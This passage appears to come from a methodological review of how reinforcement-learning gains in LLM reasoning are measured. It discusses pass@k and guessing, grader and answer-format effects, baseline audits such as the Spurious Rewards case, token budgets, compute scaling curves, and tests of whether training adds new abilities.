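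At large k, lucky guesses can reverse a comparison. Suppose a trained model can work out 60 of 100 AIME problems and gives the same wrong answer every time on each of the other 40, so its pass@1,024 is 60 percent. The base model can work out only 40, but it spreads its guesses on the other 60 evenly over the 1,000 possible answers and hits the right one at least once on about 38 of them. That raises its pass@1,024 to 78 percent. The base model looks more capable only because its guesses vary more.

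With a single attempt per question, guessing tends to shrink real gains. If both models pick one of four options at random whenever they don't know the answer, a model that knows 20 percent of the answers scores 40 percent, and one that knows 60 percent scores 70. A real gain of 40 points appears as 30. Guessing can also create an apparent gain if the base model leaves hard questions blank and the trained model always picks an option. On questions that neither can solve, this alone puts the trained model 25 points ahead.

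### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen and colleagues tried to remove lucky guesses with a stricter version of pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct. They had a second language model with 8 billion parameters judge each solution several times. They reported results under three rules, which required at least one, a majority, or all of the verdicts to be favourable.

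On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model as k grew and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning was checked too, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially wide on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their answers. The gap was smaller on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model could solve most of those problems with correct reasoning given enough attempts. Guessing therefore seems to explain much of how the base model caught up on hard problems with short answers, but not how it caught up everywhere.

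Even a mediocre judge removes most of the effect of guessing. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 5 percent of the flawed solutions that end in the right answer. A blind guesser with a one-in-1,000 chance of getting the right answer would then have at least one of 1,024 attempts accepted with probability 1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.05)¹⁰²⁴, or 5 percent, compared with 64 percent without a judge. If the judge approves 20 percent of such solutions, the probability is 19 percent.

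Wrongly rejected solutions are a more serious worry. If the judge is harsher on the base model's style of writing, it will create a gap in scores even where the reasoning is equally good. Wen and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to problems where the ordinary score was slightly above zero and the stricter score was zero, and they agreed with the judge that the reasoning contained critical errors. These are the right cases to check, but reading selected cases cannot give the judge's error rate for each model. Tu and colleagues warn that such judges' verdicts can change with the random seed or the placement of the instructions. They also point out that a model's written reasoning need not reflect the computation that produced its answer.

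Another solution is to ask for an answer that is too long to guess but that a program can still check. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), one task was to find how many activities fit into a schedule. The answer was never more than 16, and the base model's pass@k approached 100 percent. When the program required the exact list of activities, the base model scored 14 percent at k = 256, against 64 percent for the trained model. Stricter scoring does not always favour trained models, however, as they did not have this advantage on a second task, finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers.

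### When a new answer format looks like better reasoning

A model may also gain points by putting its answer in the format the grader accepts. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Asked for a runner's average speed, Qwen2.5-7B wrote in a sentence that the correct answer was B. A version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics wrote the letter B in a box. Both were right, but a grader that reads only the box marks the base model wrong. With such a grader, measured accuracy on 500 questions was 30.6 points higher after training. On the same outputs, the gain was 9.8 points with Lyu's own grader, which also reads answers stated in sentences, and 1.0 point with a public grader that accepts still more phrasings.

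Lyu repeated the comparison on four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with graders copied from public code and 4.0 points with Lyu's grader. By that measure, 82 percent of the 22.5-point gain came from the answer format. When language models read the answers instead, the figure was 77 percent.

These percentages are not corrections to any published result, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the graders to benchmarks that the graders' developers don't use them for. The percentages also don't hold for every model. On a 32-billion-parameter pair trained by a different method, format accounted for only about 2 percent of the gain, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked.

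Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how this develops over a training run. They broke the internal activity of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct into interpretable features and found that training mainly strengthened those for formatting, such as step breaks and answer markers. They also scored the model with a strict grader, which required the right answer inside the markers used in training, and a lenient one, which accepted it in any form.

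After a short training run, strict accuracy more than tripled, from 5.0 to 17.5 percent, while lenient accuracy went from 27.5 to 30.8 percent, a change well within the noise. The share of answers inside the markers rose from 9 to 53 percent. Du and colleagues then trained for another 2,000 steps, and lenient accuracy reached 40.8 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for the base model in that test. They interpret the difference as a modest real gain in reasoning. Their published error margins imply about 120 problems per test, so the model solved roughly 13 more problems than the base model. This suggests a real gain, but a larger test would be needed to confirm it.

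A lenient grader can also mislead. Zouak and colleagues followed fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and tested the result on their 347 true theorems. Their original grading program looked for a marked answer and, if it found none, took the last "true" or "false" anywhere in the text. The base model often ran out of tokens in the middle of an argument, so the program took words from unfinished reasoning as answers. Because every theorem was true, each stray "true" it took was counted as correct. Training appeared to lower the score by 17 points with this grader, but more than doubled the score with a strict grader that counted only what the model stated as its answer.

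| Comparison | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu, ARC-Challenge | gain of 30.6 points | gain of 9.8 points |
| Du and colleagues, short run | 5.0% to 17.5% | 27.5% to 30.8% |
| Du and colleagues, longer run | 5.0% to 40.8% | 30.0% to 40.8% |
| Zouak and colleagues, true theorems | 27% to 65% | 86% to 69% |

The choice of grader also affects comparisons between training methods. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with three reward functions scored 58.5 percent on school mathematics problems, while one trained with more reward functions scored about 65 percent. When the grader accepted a number outside the required tags, both models scored about 67 percent.

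Even a gain that survives lenient scoring may come from a habit the base model already had. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) separated the weight changes from 40 steps of training into a small part that brings out existing habits and a much larger remainder. In Qwen3-0.6B, the small part alone reproduced about 60 percent of the gain in accuracy. The habit was writing out longer working, which produced more correct answers. With some other models and prompts, the habit was tidier answer formatting.

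### The 2025 audit of reported baselines

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared the base-model scores in each paper with official scores or standardised evaluations of the same models. Most of the papers reported significantly lower baselines, and in several cases the trained model scored below the properly measured base model. They suggested several causes, including answer formats, parsing, sampling settings and a lack of worked examples in the prompt.

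The best-known case is *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on the MATH-500 benchmark even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. The paper gave the base model's score as 49.4 percent, while a standardised evaluation had found 64.3. The teams behind two other training projects, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, had also measured about 64 percent. Researchers at the chip company Graphcore, in a note on *Spurious Rewards*, estimated what would remain of each gain after subtracting the missing 15 points:

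| Reward used in training | Reported gain in points | Estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer in a box | 16.4 | about 0 |
| Random | 21.4 | about 5 |
| Wrong answers only | 24.6 | about 10 |
| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 15 |

This subtraction assumes that a better evaluation would raise the base model's score and leave the trained models' scores unchanged. If it raised all the scores equally, the original gains would stand. The auditors could not check this because, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. The audit therefore shows that the reported gains were not established, but not that they were false.

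*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, later work by the *Spurious Rewards* team, supports part of the criticism. It reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training. It attributes the gains from meaningless rewards mainly to this model family's habit of solving problems by writing computer code. Training made the habit more frequent. Llama and OLMo models, which lack it, often gained nothing from these rewards. The team now recommends that studies test several model families and include a meaningless reward as a control.

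The audit also covered *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), which raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0 to 73.6 percent on MATH-500 by training it on a single problem. Lyu notes that rewarding format alone recovers most of that gain.

### Rewarding the format alone

A useful control is a format-only reward, which the model gets for putting an answer in the required place, whether or not the answer is right. If this raises the score as much as a reward for correct answers does, the study has no evidence that rewarding correctness taught the model anything more. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which rewards a model for being confident, includes this control. The confidence reward was sometimes no better than the format reward, and occasionally slightly worse, but the paper reports a consistent advantage across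 datasets and model sizes.

The control can also reduce accuracy. In a small experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct received a reward for putting its answer in tags, whether or not the answer was right. Over 100 training steps, the share of answers in the required format rose from 44 to 100 percent, while accuracy fell from 23 to 2.5 percent, a drop that could not be seen from the reward alone. This was a single run with a small test set, but the drop is too large to dismiss as noise.

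### A fairer way to score

The basic precaution is to score every model with both a strict and a lenient grader. Researchers can do this on stored outputs, without retraining. If only the strict score rises, the model has probably learned the format. If both rise, it is giving more correct answers.

The lenient grader needs checking against a sample of outputs from each model. In the small experiment above, a language model identified the final answer in 500 outputs, and 140 of those answers were correct. A grader that read only the tags found 44 of the 140. One that accepted the right number anywhere in the text found 135, but also accepted 57 wrong answers. A grader that took the last number in the text worked best, finding 128 correct answers and accepting only 5 wrong ones.

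The base model's prompt should also include a few examples of the required format. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, examples raised a base model's score on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, almost level with the trained model's 76.0 percent. On the harder MATH-500, they raised the base model's score only from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model without examples. The same examples lowered the trained model's MATH-500 score to 45.0 percent. The apparent gain from training on MATH-500 is therefore about 25 points if neither model gets examples and about zero if both do. A fairer comparison gives each model the prompt that works best for it, chosen on separate problems, which would leave a gain of about 16 points here.

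A study should count answers the grader cannot read as failures and report their share for each model. It should list attempts cut off by the token limit separately, because they need a different fix. Similar shares across models are reassuring but do not guarantee a fair comparison. Lyu's grader found an answer in 87 percent of the base models' outputs and 88 percent of the trained models', but the answers it missed were more often correct for the trained models. That is why format accounted for slightly less of the gain when language models were used to read the answers.

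Finally, a study should test the models on at least one answer format that the training did not use. Some models are sensitive to a change of format even before the training under study. In *R³L* (2026), two Qwen2.5 models scored about 7 points lower on GSM8K when they had to put answers in tags instead of their usual box, while a Llama model scored about the same either way. The prompt must clearly ask for the new format. One of the graders Lyu tested looks for a line beginning "Answer:". Lyu's prompts never requested that line, and the grader gave the trained models zero in most comparisons.

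A benchmark whose format the base model already follows can serve a similar purpose. Zouak and colleagues' base model scored only 13 percent on MATH-500, largely because it did not follow the answer template, and training raised its score to 65 percent. On GSM8K, where the base model already formatted its answers correctly, training raised the score from 83 to 88 percent. The GSM8K gain is smaller, but it is better evidence of improved reasoning.

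## Setting token and compute budgets

Researchers must decide how much text each model may write and how long to train it. The token budget also limits which tasks a model can pass, an effect that is easy to overlook. Unfinished attempts score zero, so a task whose solution needs more tokens than the budget allows always counts as a failure in the average. Some models write much more than others, so the same budget rules out different tasks for different models.

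*Broken Chains* (2026) cut the budgets of several leading models and found large differences in how well they performed. With 30 percent of the full budget, xAI's Grok still scored 80 to 90 percent, while OpenAI's model scored 10 to 27 percent and DeepSeek's 7 to 47 percent, depending on the form of reasoning. A model can even score lower when its reasoning is cut short than when it writes out none. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17 percent with half the budget and 53 percent with no written reasoning.

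Verma notes that researchers often copy the token limit from a setup for models that answer briefly. A limit that is high enough for those models can cut off most attempts by a model that reasons at length.

### Splitting a gain into finishing and reliability

Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separates two ways a model can gain under a token limit. It can finish more of its attempts, or it can be right more often when it finishes. Let f be the share of attempts that finish and r the share of finished attempts that are right, with the subscript 0 for the base model and 1 for the trained one. Pass@1 is then f × r, and its change is the sum of two parts:

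finishing = (f₁ − f₀) × r₁

reliability = f₀ × (r₁ − r₀)

Suppose a base model finishes 50 percent of its attempts and gets 80 percent of those right, so it scores 40 percent. The trained model finishes 95 percent and also gets 80 percent of those right, so it scores 76 percent. The whole 36-point gain (0.45 × 0.80) comes from finishing more attempts, with none from reliability, and the base model might match the trained model's score if it had more tokens.

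When both shares change, the split depends slightly on the order of the calculation. If the trained model were right on 90 percent of its finished attempts, the gain would be 45.5 points. The formulas attribute 40.5 of those points to finishing and 5 to reliability. If the extra finished attempts were instead valued at the reliability before training, finishing would account for 36 points and reliability for 9.5. In Shan Yang's data, switching the order changed which part was larger in only a few cases, none of them at the tightest limits.

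### Twenty trained models and their bases

Shan Yang applied the split to 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, comparing each with the model it was trained from. All the base models already wrote long reasoning before answering. Each model attempted every problem eight times, across 300 physics problems and the 500 problems in MATH-500.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the base models finished 12 to 65 percent of their physics attempts and 56 to 90 percent of their MATH-500 attempts. Changes in how often models finished accounted for 82 percent of the change in scores at these limits, with gains and losses both counted by their absolute size. The share was 92 percent on MATH-500, where finished attempts were usually right already, and 71 percent on physics.

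A base model that runs out of tokens might have failed even with more. To test this, Shan Yang used four of the eight attempts to pick problems on which the trained model finished more often and scored higher, then scored both models on the other four. On the problems picked at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68 percent and the base models 44 percent. With 64,000 tokens, the base models reached 80 percent. On the problems picked at 8,000 tokens, raising the limit to 64,000 improved the base models' score from 38 to 59 percent, compared with 65 percent for the trained models. Most of the advantage on these problems therefore came from the limit. Regression to the mean cannot explain the result, because Shan Yang used separate attempts to pick the problems and to score the models.

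The reward helps explain why training has this effect, because under a tight limit the clearest difference between rewarded and unrewarded attempts is whether they finished. In a separate experiment, Shan Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics with a limit of 12,000 tokens. Its score on hard held-out problems rose from 16 to 26 percent. The share of attempts it finished rose from 39 to 69 percent, while the share of finished attempts that were right stayed at 38 percent.

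The pattern changes when the token limit is high enough for the base model to finish. For 16 of the 20 models, the base finished at least 93 percent of its physics attempts within the limit used in training. Reliability rose in all 16, adding 3.2 points on average, while finishing more attempts added 0.2. For the other four, finishing more attempts added 7.8 points and reliability added 0.2. The table shows changes in points on the physics problems for six of the models. "Matched" reliability counts only problems that both models nearly always finish.

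| Trained model | Token limit | Attempts finished, base → trained | Total change | Finishing | Reliability | Matched reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 8,000 | 45% → 99% | +17.8 | +20.3 | −2.6 | +2.3 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek | 16,000 | 82% → 98% | +9.2 | +6.3 | +3.2 | +4.8 |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 24,000 | 94% → 99% | +8.4 | +2.5 | +5.2 | +7.1 |
| AceReason-14B | 32,000 | 99% → 100% | +6.1 | +0.6 | +4.5 | +4.2 |
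| QuestA | 24,000 | 98% → 81% | +2.1 | −3.6 | +5.1 | +4.5 |
| Polaris-1.7B | 48,000 | 99% → 90% | 0.0 | −2.7 | +2.3 | +1.5 |

The sum of the two parts can differ slightly from the total because Shan Yang separately counts the problems that only one of the models solved. These problems added at most 2.1 points on any test set.

The developers of these 20 models report scores at limits of 32,000 tokens or more, where their base models rarely run out of tokens, so these results do not mean that 82 percent of the published gains came from finishing. Some of the reliability gain also comes from answer formats. In a check of 40 problems that trained models solved more often than their base models, 12 of the differences were due to the form of the answer or its grading. The 20 models also come from only seven base models, so they are not independent tests.

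### Why reliability can fall when a model improves

ProRL v2's negative reliability is misleading. Harder problems usually need longer solutions, so a tight token limit cuts off the base model mainly on hard problems. When training teaches the model to finish those too, more of its finished attempts are on hard problems, which lowers the share that are right.

Suppose the base model finishes 50 of 100 problems and gets 40 right. The trained model finishes the same 50 plus 45 longer ones, and gets 42 of the first group and 27 of the second right. Its score rises from 40 to 69 percent, while its reliability, the share of finished problems it gets right, falls from 80 to 73 percent. By the formulas, finishing more problems contributes 33 points to the gain and reliability contributes minus 4. The fall in reliability is a composition effect, because the trained model did better on the problems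 the base model had finished and the longer problems lowered its average.

Comparing only the problems that both models finish removes this effect. In the example, the trained model gets two more of those 50 problems right, so reliability accounts for 2 points of the gain and finishing more problems accounts for the other 27. Shan Yang counts a problem as finished by both models if each completes at least seven of its eight attempts. For ProRL v2, the matched comparison turns a loss of 2.6 points into a gain of 2.3.

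The ordinary split can also overstate a reliability gain. On a set of 276 recent competition problems, QuestA finished 63 percent of its attempts, while its base model finished 93 percent. QuestA's finished attempts therefore included fewer hard problems. Its reliability gain was 18.9 points under the ordinary split but 8.7 in the matched comparison.

Matching leaves out the long problems, so it doesn't measure reliability on them. When the limit is very tight, few problems remain. Developers trained Open-RS3 with a limit of about 3,600 tokens, and its matched figure is based on ten problems.

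### One pair of models at three limits

Changing the token limit alone can also change a study's conclusion. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested DeepScaleR-1.5B and its base model on the same 1,000 mathematics problems with three token limits. Yang was testing whether the base model overtakes the trained one when both get many attempts, as Yue and colleagues had reported for other models.

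| Token limit | Base attempts cut off | Trained attempts cut off | Gain in pass@1, in points | Does the base model overtake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 | No |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 | Apparently, but the evidence is too weak |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 | Yes |

The trained model's lead in single attempts was 60 percent smaller at the loosest token limit than at the tightest. A study run only at 8,000 tokens would have reported a large gain and no loss at up to 64 attempts. At 32,000 tokens, it would have reported a modest gain in single attempts and a small but statistically supported loss with many attempts.

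Half of the 1,000 problems came from DeepScaleR's own training data, so Chen Yang repeated the test at 32,000 tokens on 1,060 competition problems that were not in it. DeepScaleR again led its base model in single attempts, by 7.6 points, and fell behind when both had many attempts. For two larger models, each with 7 billion parameters, the results did not support a loss against their base. The base model therefore does overtake some trained models, but a tight token limit can hide this.

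A tight token limit sometimes favours the base model over the trained one. On programming problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL both beat their base model in single attempts at 8,000 tokens, but both fell below it at 2,000 tokens. The 2,000-token limit cut off half of the base model's attempts and 61 to 82 percent of the trained models' attempts.

A model may also fail to finish because it is repeating itself rather than working toward an answer, in which case a higher limit would not help. In Chen Yang's tests, the small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to stop within 8,000 tokens on 78 percent of its attempts, while two versions trained by reinforcement learning failed to stop on only 2 to 3 percent. If the base model was repeating itself, learning to stop was a real improvement. Researchers can find out by raising the limit or reading a sample of the truncated attempts.

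### Attempts that run too long or time out

A study that discards attempts that exceed a limit, instead of scoring them as failures, measures only reliability on the remaining attempts. In the example of the 100 problems, such a study would report that accuracy fell from 80 to 73 percent, although the trained model solved 29 more problems.

The same problem arises with agents, which take many steps to complete a task and may have limits on steps or time as well as tokens. A time limit also makes the result depend on the hardware, since an attempt that finishes on one machine may time out on a slower or busier one. If a study drops the tasks that timed out for either model, the remaining tasks will tend to be short, and a gain on them may not carry over to longer tasks.

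Long attempts also use a lot of compute during training. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate from an agent's early steps whether an attempt will succeed. When the predictor is confident enough, the software stops the attempt and uses the predicted outcome as the reward. This saves compute, but if the predictor misclassifies slow successes as failures, training will discourage them. The method can limit this risk by letting a set number of attempts at each task run to the end.

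Another option is to make the model answer when its budget runs out. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) did this during training, cutting off long reasoning by inserting a sentence that told the model time was up and asked for a final answer. This lets unfinished work earn credit, but it also allows more guessing, so a study that tests models this way should do it for both models being compared and report how often it happened.

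### Choosing a limit that fits the claim

If a product allows only short answers, a tight limit is the right test, and users will notice the benefit of a model that finishes. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 62.4 percent on average when allowed 8,000 tokens. When allowed about 2,000, it scored 31.9 percent, and 93 percent of its attempts hit the limit. Versions trained to be brief used about 2,000 tokens on average and scored within 1.4 points of the original 62.4 percent. That is a large improvement for anyone who pays by the token, even if the model knows no more mathematics. The advantage would probably be somewhat smaller under a strict 2,000-token limit, because some of the brief versions' attempts were longer than the average.

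A study of this kind supports the claim that the trained model does better within the budget, but not the claim that it reasons better. It should also give the base model a setup suited to the budget. At half its budget, DeepSeek-V3.2 did three times as well when it skipped written reasoning, so letting it reason until the limit cut it off would have made it an unfairly weak baseline.

For claims about reasoning, Shan Yang recommends comparing a model with its base model at or above the token limit used in training. Below that limit, a model that learned to write at length looks worse than it is. On the physics problems, QuestA and two Polaris models scored below their bases at 16,000 tokens, but not at their training limits of 24,000 to 52,000. A model can still score below its base at the higher limit, however, as QuestA did by 7 points on MATH-500.

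The training limit may still be too low for the base model. ProRL v2's limit of 8,000 tokens satisfies the rule, but its base model finished fewer than half of its physics attempts within that limit. The limit therefore also has to be high enough for the base model to finish nearly all its attempts, or as many as it would at any limit. Verma advises counting how often attempts hit the limit before trusting a score, and rerunning the test with a higher limit if a meaningful share did. Researchers comparing models should count these attempts separately for each model.

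### What short training runs can show

The amount of training can also bias a comparison. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so many studies compare methods in short runs on small models. These runs may favor a method that learns quickly over a slower one that would do better with more training.

Khatri and colleagues studied this with more than 400,000 hours of GPU time, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They described each method's progress with an S-shaped curve:

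R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the score on problems held out from training, R₀ is the score at the start, and C is the computation used so far. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, M is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two methods start at 30 percent, both with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 50 percent and gets halfway there in 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60 percent but needs 4,000 hours to get halfway. After 1,000 hours, the first is at 40 percent and the second at 36. They draw level after 5,000 hours, and after 20,000 the second is at 55 percent and the first at 49. A study that stopped at 1,000 hours would correctly rank the methods at that budget, but the ranking would be wrong for any run longer than 5,000 hours.

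Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals. Training on small batches of problems looked better early on, but larger batches overtook them. Raising the token limit in training from 14,000 to 32,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. Studies that use short attempts and short runs to save money are therefore likely to miss the benefit of longer reasoning.

They also argue that researchers can predict the long-run result without doing the full training run. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of their runs closely predicted the scores at 16,000, and a curve fitted up to 50,000 hours predicted the score at 100,000. Three repeats of the same training gave ceilings that varied by about 2 points in either direction, so smaller differences between methods may be noise.

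Most studies could not use this approach as it stands, because Khatri and colleagues' "early" stage is longer than many entire runs. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because including them made the curves unstable. A short run also cannot distinguish a low ceiling reached quickly from a high one reached slowly. When C is much smaller than M, the gain is approximately (A − R₀) × (C/M)ᴮ, so if B is 1, doubling both the possible gain and M leaves the early curve almost unchanged. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in its experiments, where most runs covered only the early part of the curve.

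To test how much the choice of curve matters, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves, one that levels off and one that keeps rising with the logarithm of computation, to the first 200 steps of two training runs. Both curves fitted almost perfectly. When the runs continued to step 350, using nearly twice the computation, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the rising curve, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for programming and planning. Together, these studies support forecasts to about twice the computation already used, mainly on problems like those in training, but not estimates of a final ceiling from a run that has not begun to level off.

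### Whether rankings hold at larger scale

A method's ranking can also depend on how many attempts it makes at each problem during training. In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found that few attempts per problem gave fast early gains that soon levelled off, while more attempts worked better at larger budgets. The best number of attempts grew with the budget up to a point, which came sooner on hard problems. Khatri and colleagues had found little difference between 8 and 32 attempts, but they tried a much narrower range and, as attempts increased, put fewer problems in each batch to keep the total batch size fixed.

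Cheng and colleagues kept only the points in each run where the score reached a new record, so noise probably makes the scores in their curves a little too high. But this bias is unlikely to explain the large differences between their settings.

A comparison that uses little compute can't detect the advantage of some methods. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a training rule that gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. The rule divides each problem's update by the share of attempts that succeeded, so it depends on having several attempts. With only two per problem, it is mathematically the same as a standard form of reinforcement learning. A study that used two attempts to save compute would therefore find no difference between the methods, even if one is better with more attempts.

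The ranking of post-training methods can also change with model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight methods on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of reinforcement learning scored highest, with 58.0 percent. SimPO, a preference-tuning method, came last of the five main methods with 38.7 percent, behind supervised fine-tuning at 54.4. At 7 billion, SimPO came first with 85.8 percent, while supervised fine-tuning scored 76.4 and the base model 75.8.

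This is a reason not to extend small-scale rankings to larger models, but it is weak evidence about which method is best. Li did not run reinforcement learning, the winner at 1.5 billion parameters, at the largest size, so it was not compared with SimPO there. The roughly 240 training runs took about 235 GPU-hours in total, or about one GPU-hour each. Formatting also accounts for much of the reversal. A more lenient grader would lower SimPO's score at 7 billion parameters by 4.9 points and raise that of supervised fine-tuning by 3.9, shrinking the gap between them from 9.4 points to about half a point.

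The gap between methods also depended on the test. Xiaoyi Li trained the models on GSM8K's training problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, the five main methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only half a point on the harder MATH benchmark.

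## Testing whether training solved problems the base model could not

After training, a model may solve problems that its base model could not, or it may only become more reliable on problems the base model already solved occasionally. Either change raises pass@1, so researchers usually try to distinguish them by comparing the two models' pass@k at large k. They have reached opposite conclusions, partly because selecting problems the base model never solved is itself a noisy way to filter tasks.

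### The case against new abilities

Yue and colleagues started the dispute in 2025 with tests on six mathematics benchmarks, programming problems and questions about images. With one attempt per problem, the models trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

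Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but that the model loses some of the rarer ones. Researchers call this sharpening. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

The researchers anticipated the objection that the base models were only guessing. The base models also overtook the trained models in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test. For mathematics, the researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5 percent. Each model had solved 25 such problems. The base model's reasoning was sound at least once on 24 of its problems, and the trained model's on 23. Guessing matters more on AIME, where the trained model stayed ahead when Wen and colleagues checked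 the reasoning.

"Could already produce" is also meaningful only for a stated number of attempts, because a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution.

### Three reports of expansion

The ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. Its second version used 3,000 training steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The developers argue that most studies stop training before new abilities can appear. They reported gains even on tasks where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had, and found the largest gains where the base model started weakest. But a low starting score leaves more room to improve, so that pattern alone does not show whether the model gained new abilities or became more reliable at using existing ones.

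Standard reinforcement learning gives a model little to learn from when every attempt at a problem fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore added a small amount of teaching. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find problems at the edge of its ability. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 to 43 of those problems, then applied reinforcement learning to a wider set of problems.

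The experiment used five models and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. On average, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Regression to the mean cannot explain this gain, because the average covers every test problem.

Luck can also affect the study's count of newly solved problems. In 538 cases, a base model failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts. The trained model solved 226 of these, leaving 312 unsolved. But the trained models failed in 350 cases overall, so in 38 cases they failed on a problem their base model had solved. The net gain was 188, and luck contributed to both the gains and the losses.

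The size of the gain is also uncertain for other reasons. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the published pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems, but the count gives 86. Another base model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved only 15 percent of MATH-500 problems in one attempt, while smaller reasoning models in Shan Yang's study were right on 85 to 91 percent of the attempts they finished. The DeepSeek model probably ran out of tokens or gave answers the grader could not read, and Cai and colleagues do not state their token limit. They also had no comparison model that received the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so their results cannot show whether the solutions or the reinforcement learning extended the models' range.

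In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. In a copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 percent, and pass@32 rose as well. When they first fine-tuned a copy on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that sharpening comes from the earlier fine-tuning rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

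The results also fit a simpler explanation. From 10 billion tokens on, the two routes ended at about the same pass@32. On the second route, fine-tuning had already raised pass@32, which left less for reinforcement learning to add. Under this explanation, whether reinforcement learning appears to expand a model's abilities or sharpen existing ones depends on which model is used as the base.

Two choices limit the evidence further. Some training runs failed to improve between 4 and 10 billion tokens, and the reported results cover only the runs that worked. The tests also allowed at most 32 attempts, and many of the reversals in other studies appear only with more.

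### What zero successes can show

Suppose a model fails all n of its attempts at a problem. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper bound on the success rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |

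Eight failed attempts are very weak evidence that the base model cannot solve a problem. Even after 128 failures, its true success rate could be 2.3 percent per attempt, which would give it a 95 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in another 128 attempts.

The bound applies to a single problem chosen in advance. Searching a large pool for problems with no successes will also pick up some that the base model can solve, even with 128 attempts at each. Of 100 problems with a true success rate of 1 percent, about 28 will show no success. The beta-binomial formula can estimate how common such problems are from the whole pool's scores.

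Du and colleagues provide a clear case. They collected 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong, with sampling randomness switched off, and that its trained version got right. Training seemed to have fixed these problems. The researchers then gave the base model 64 attempts at each, with randomness switched on:

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

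Training had made the base model's occasional successes more reliable. The result does not completely rule out new abilities. By the same formula, 29 out of 29 is compatible with the base model failing up to 10 percent of such problems in all 64 attempts, and the share could be higher on harder benchmarks.

### Counting wins in both directions

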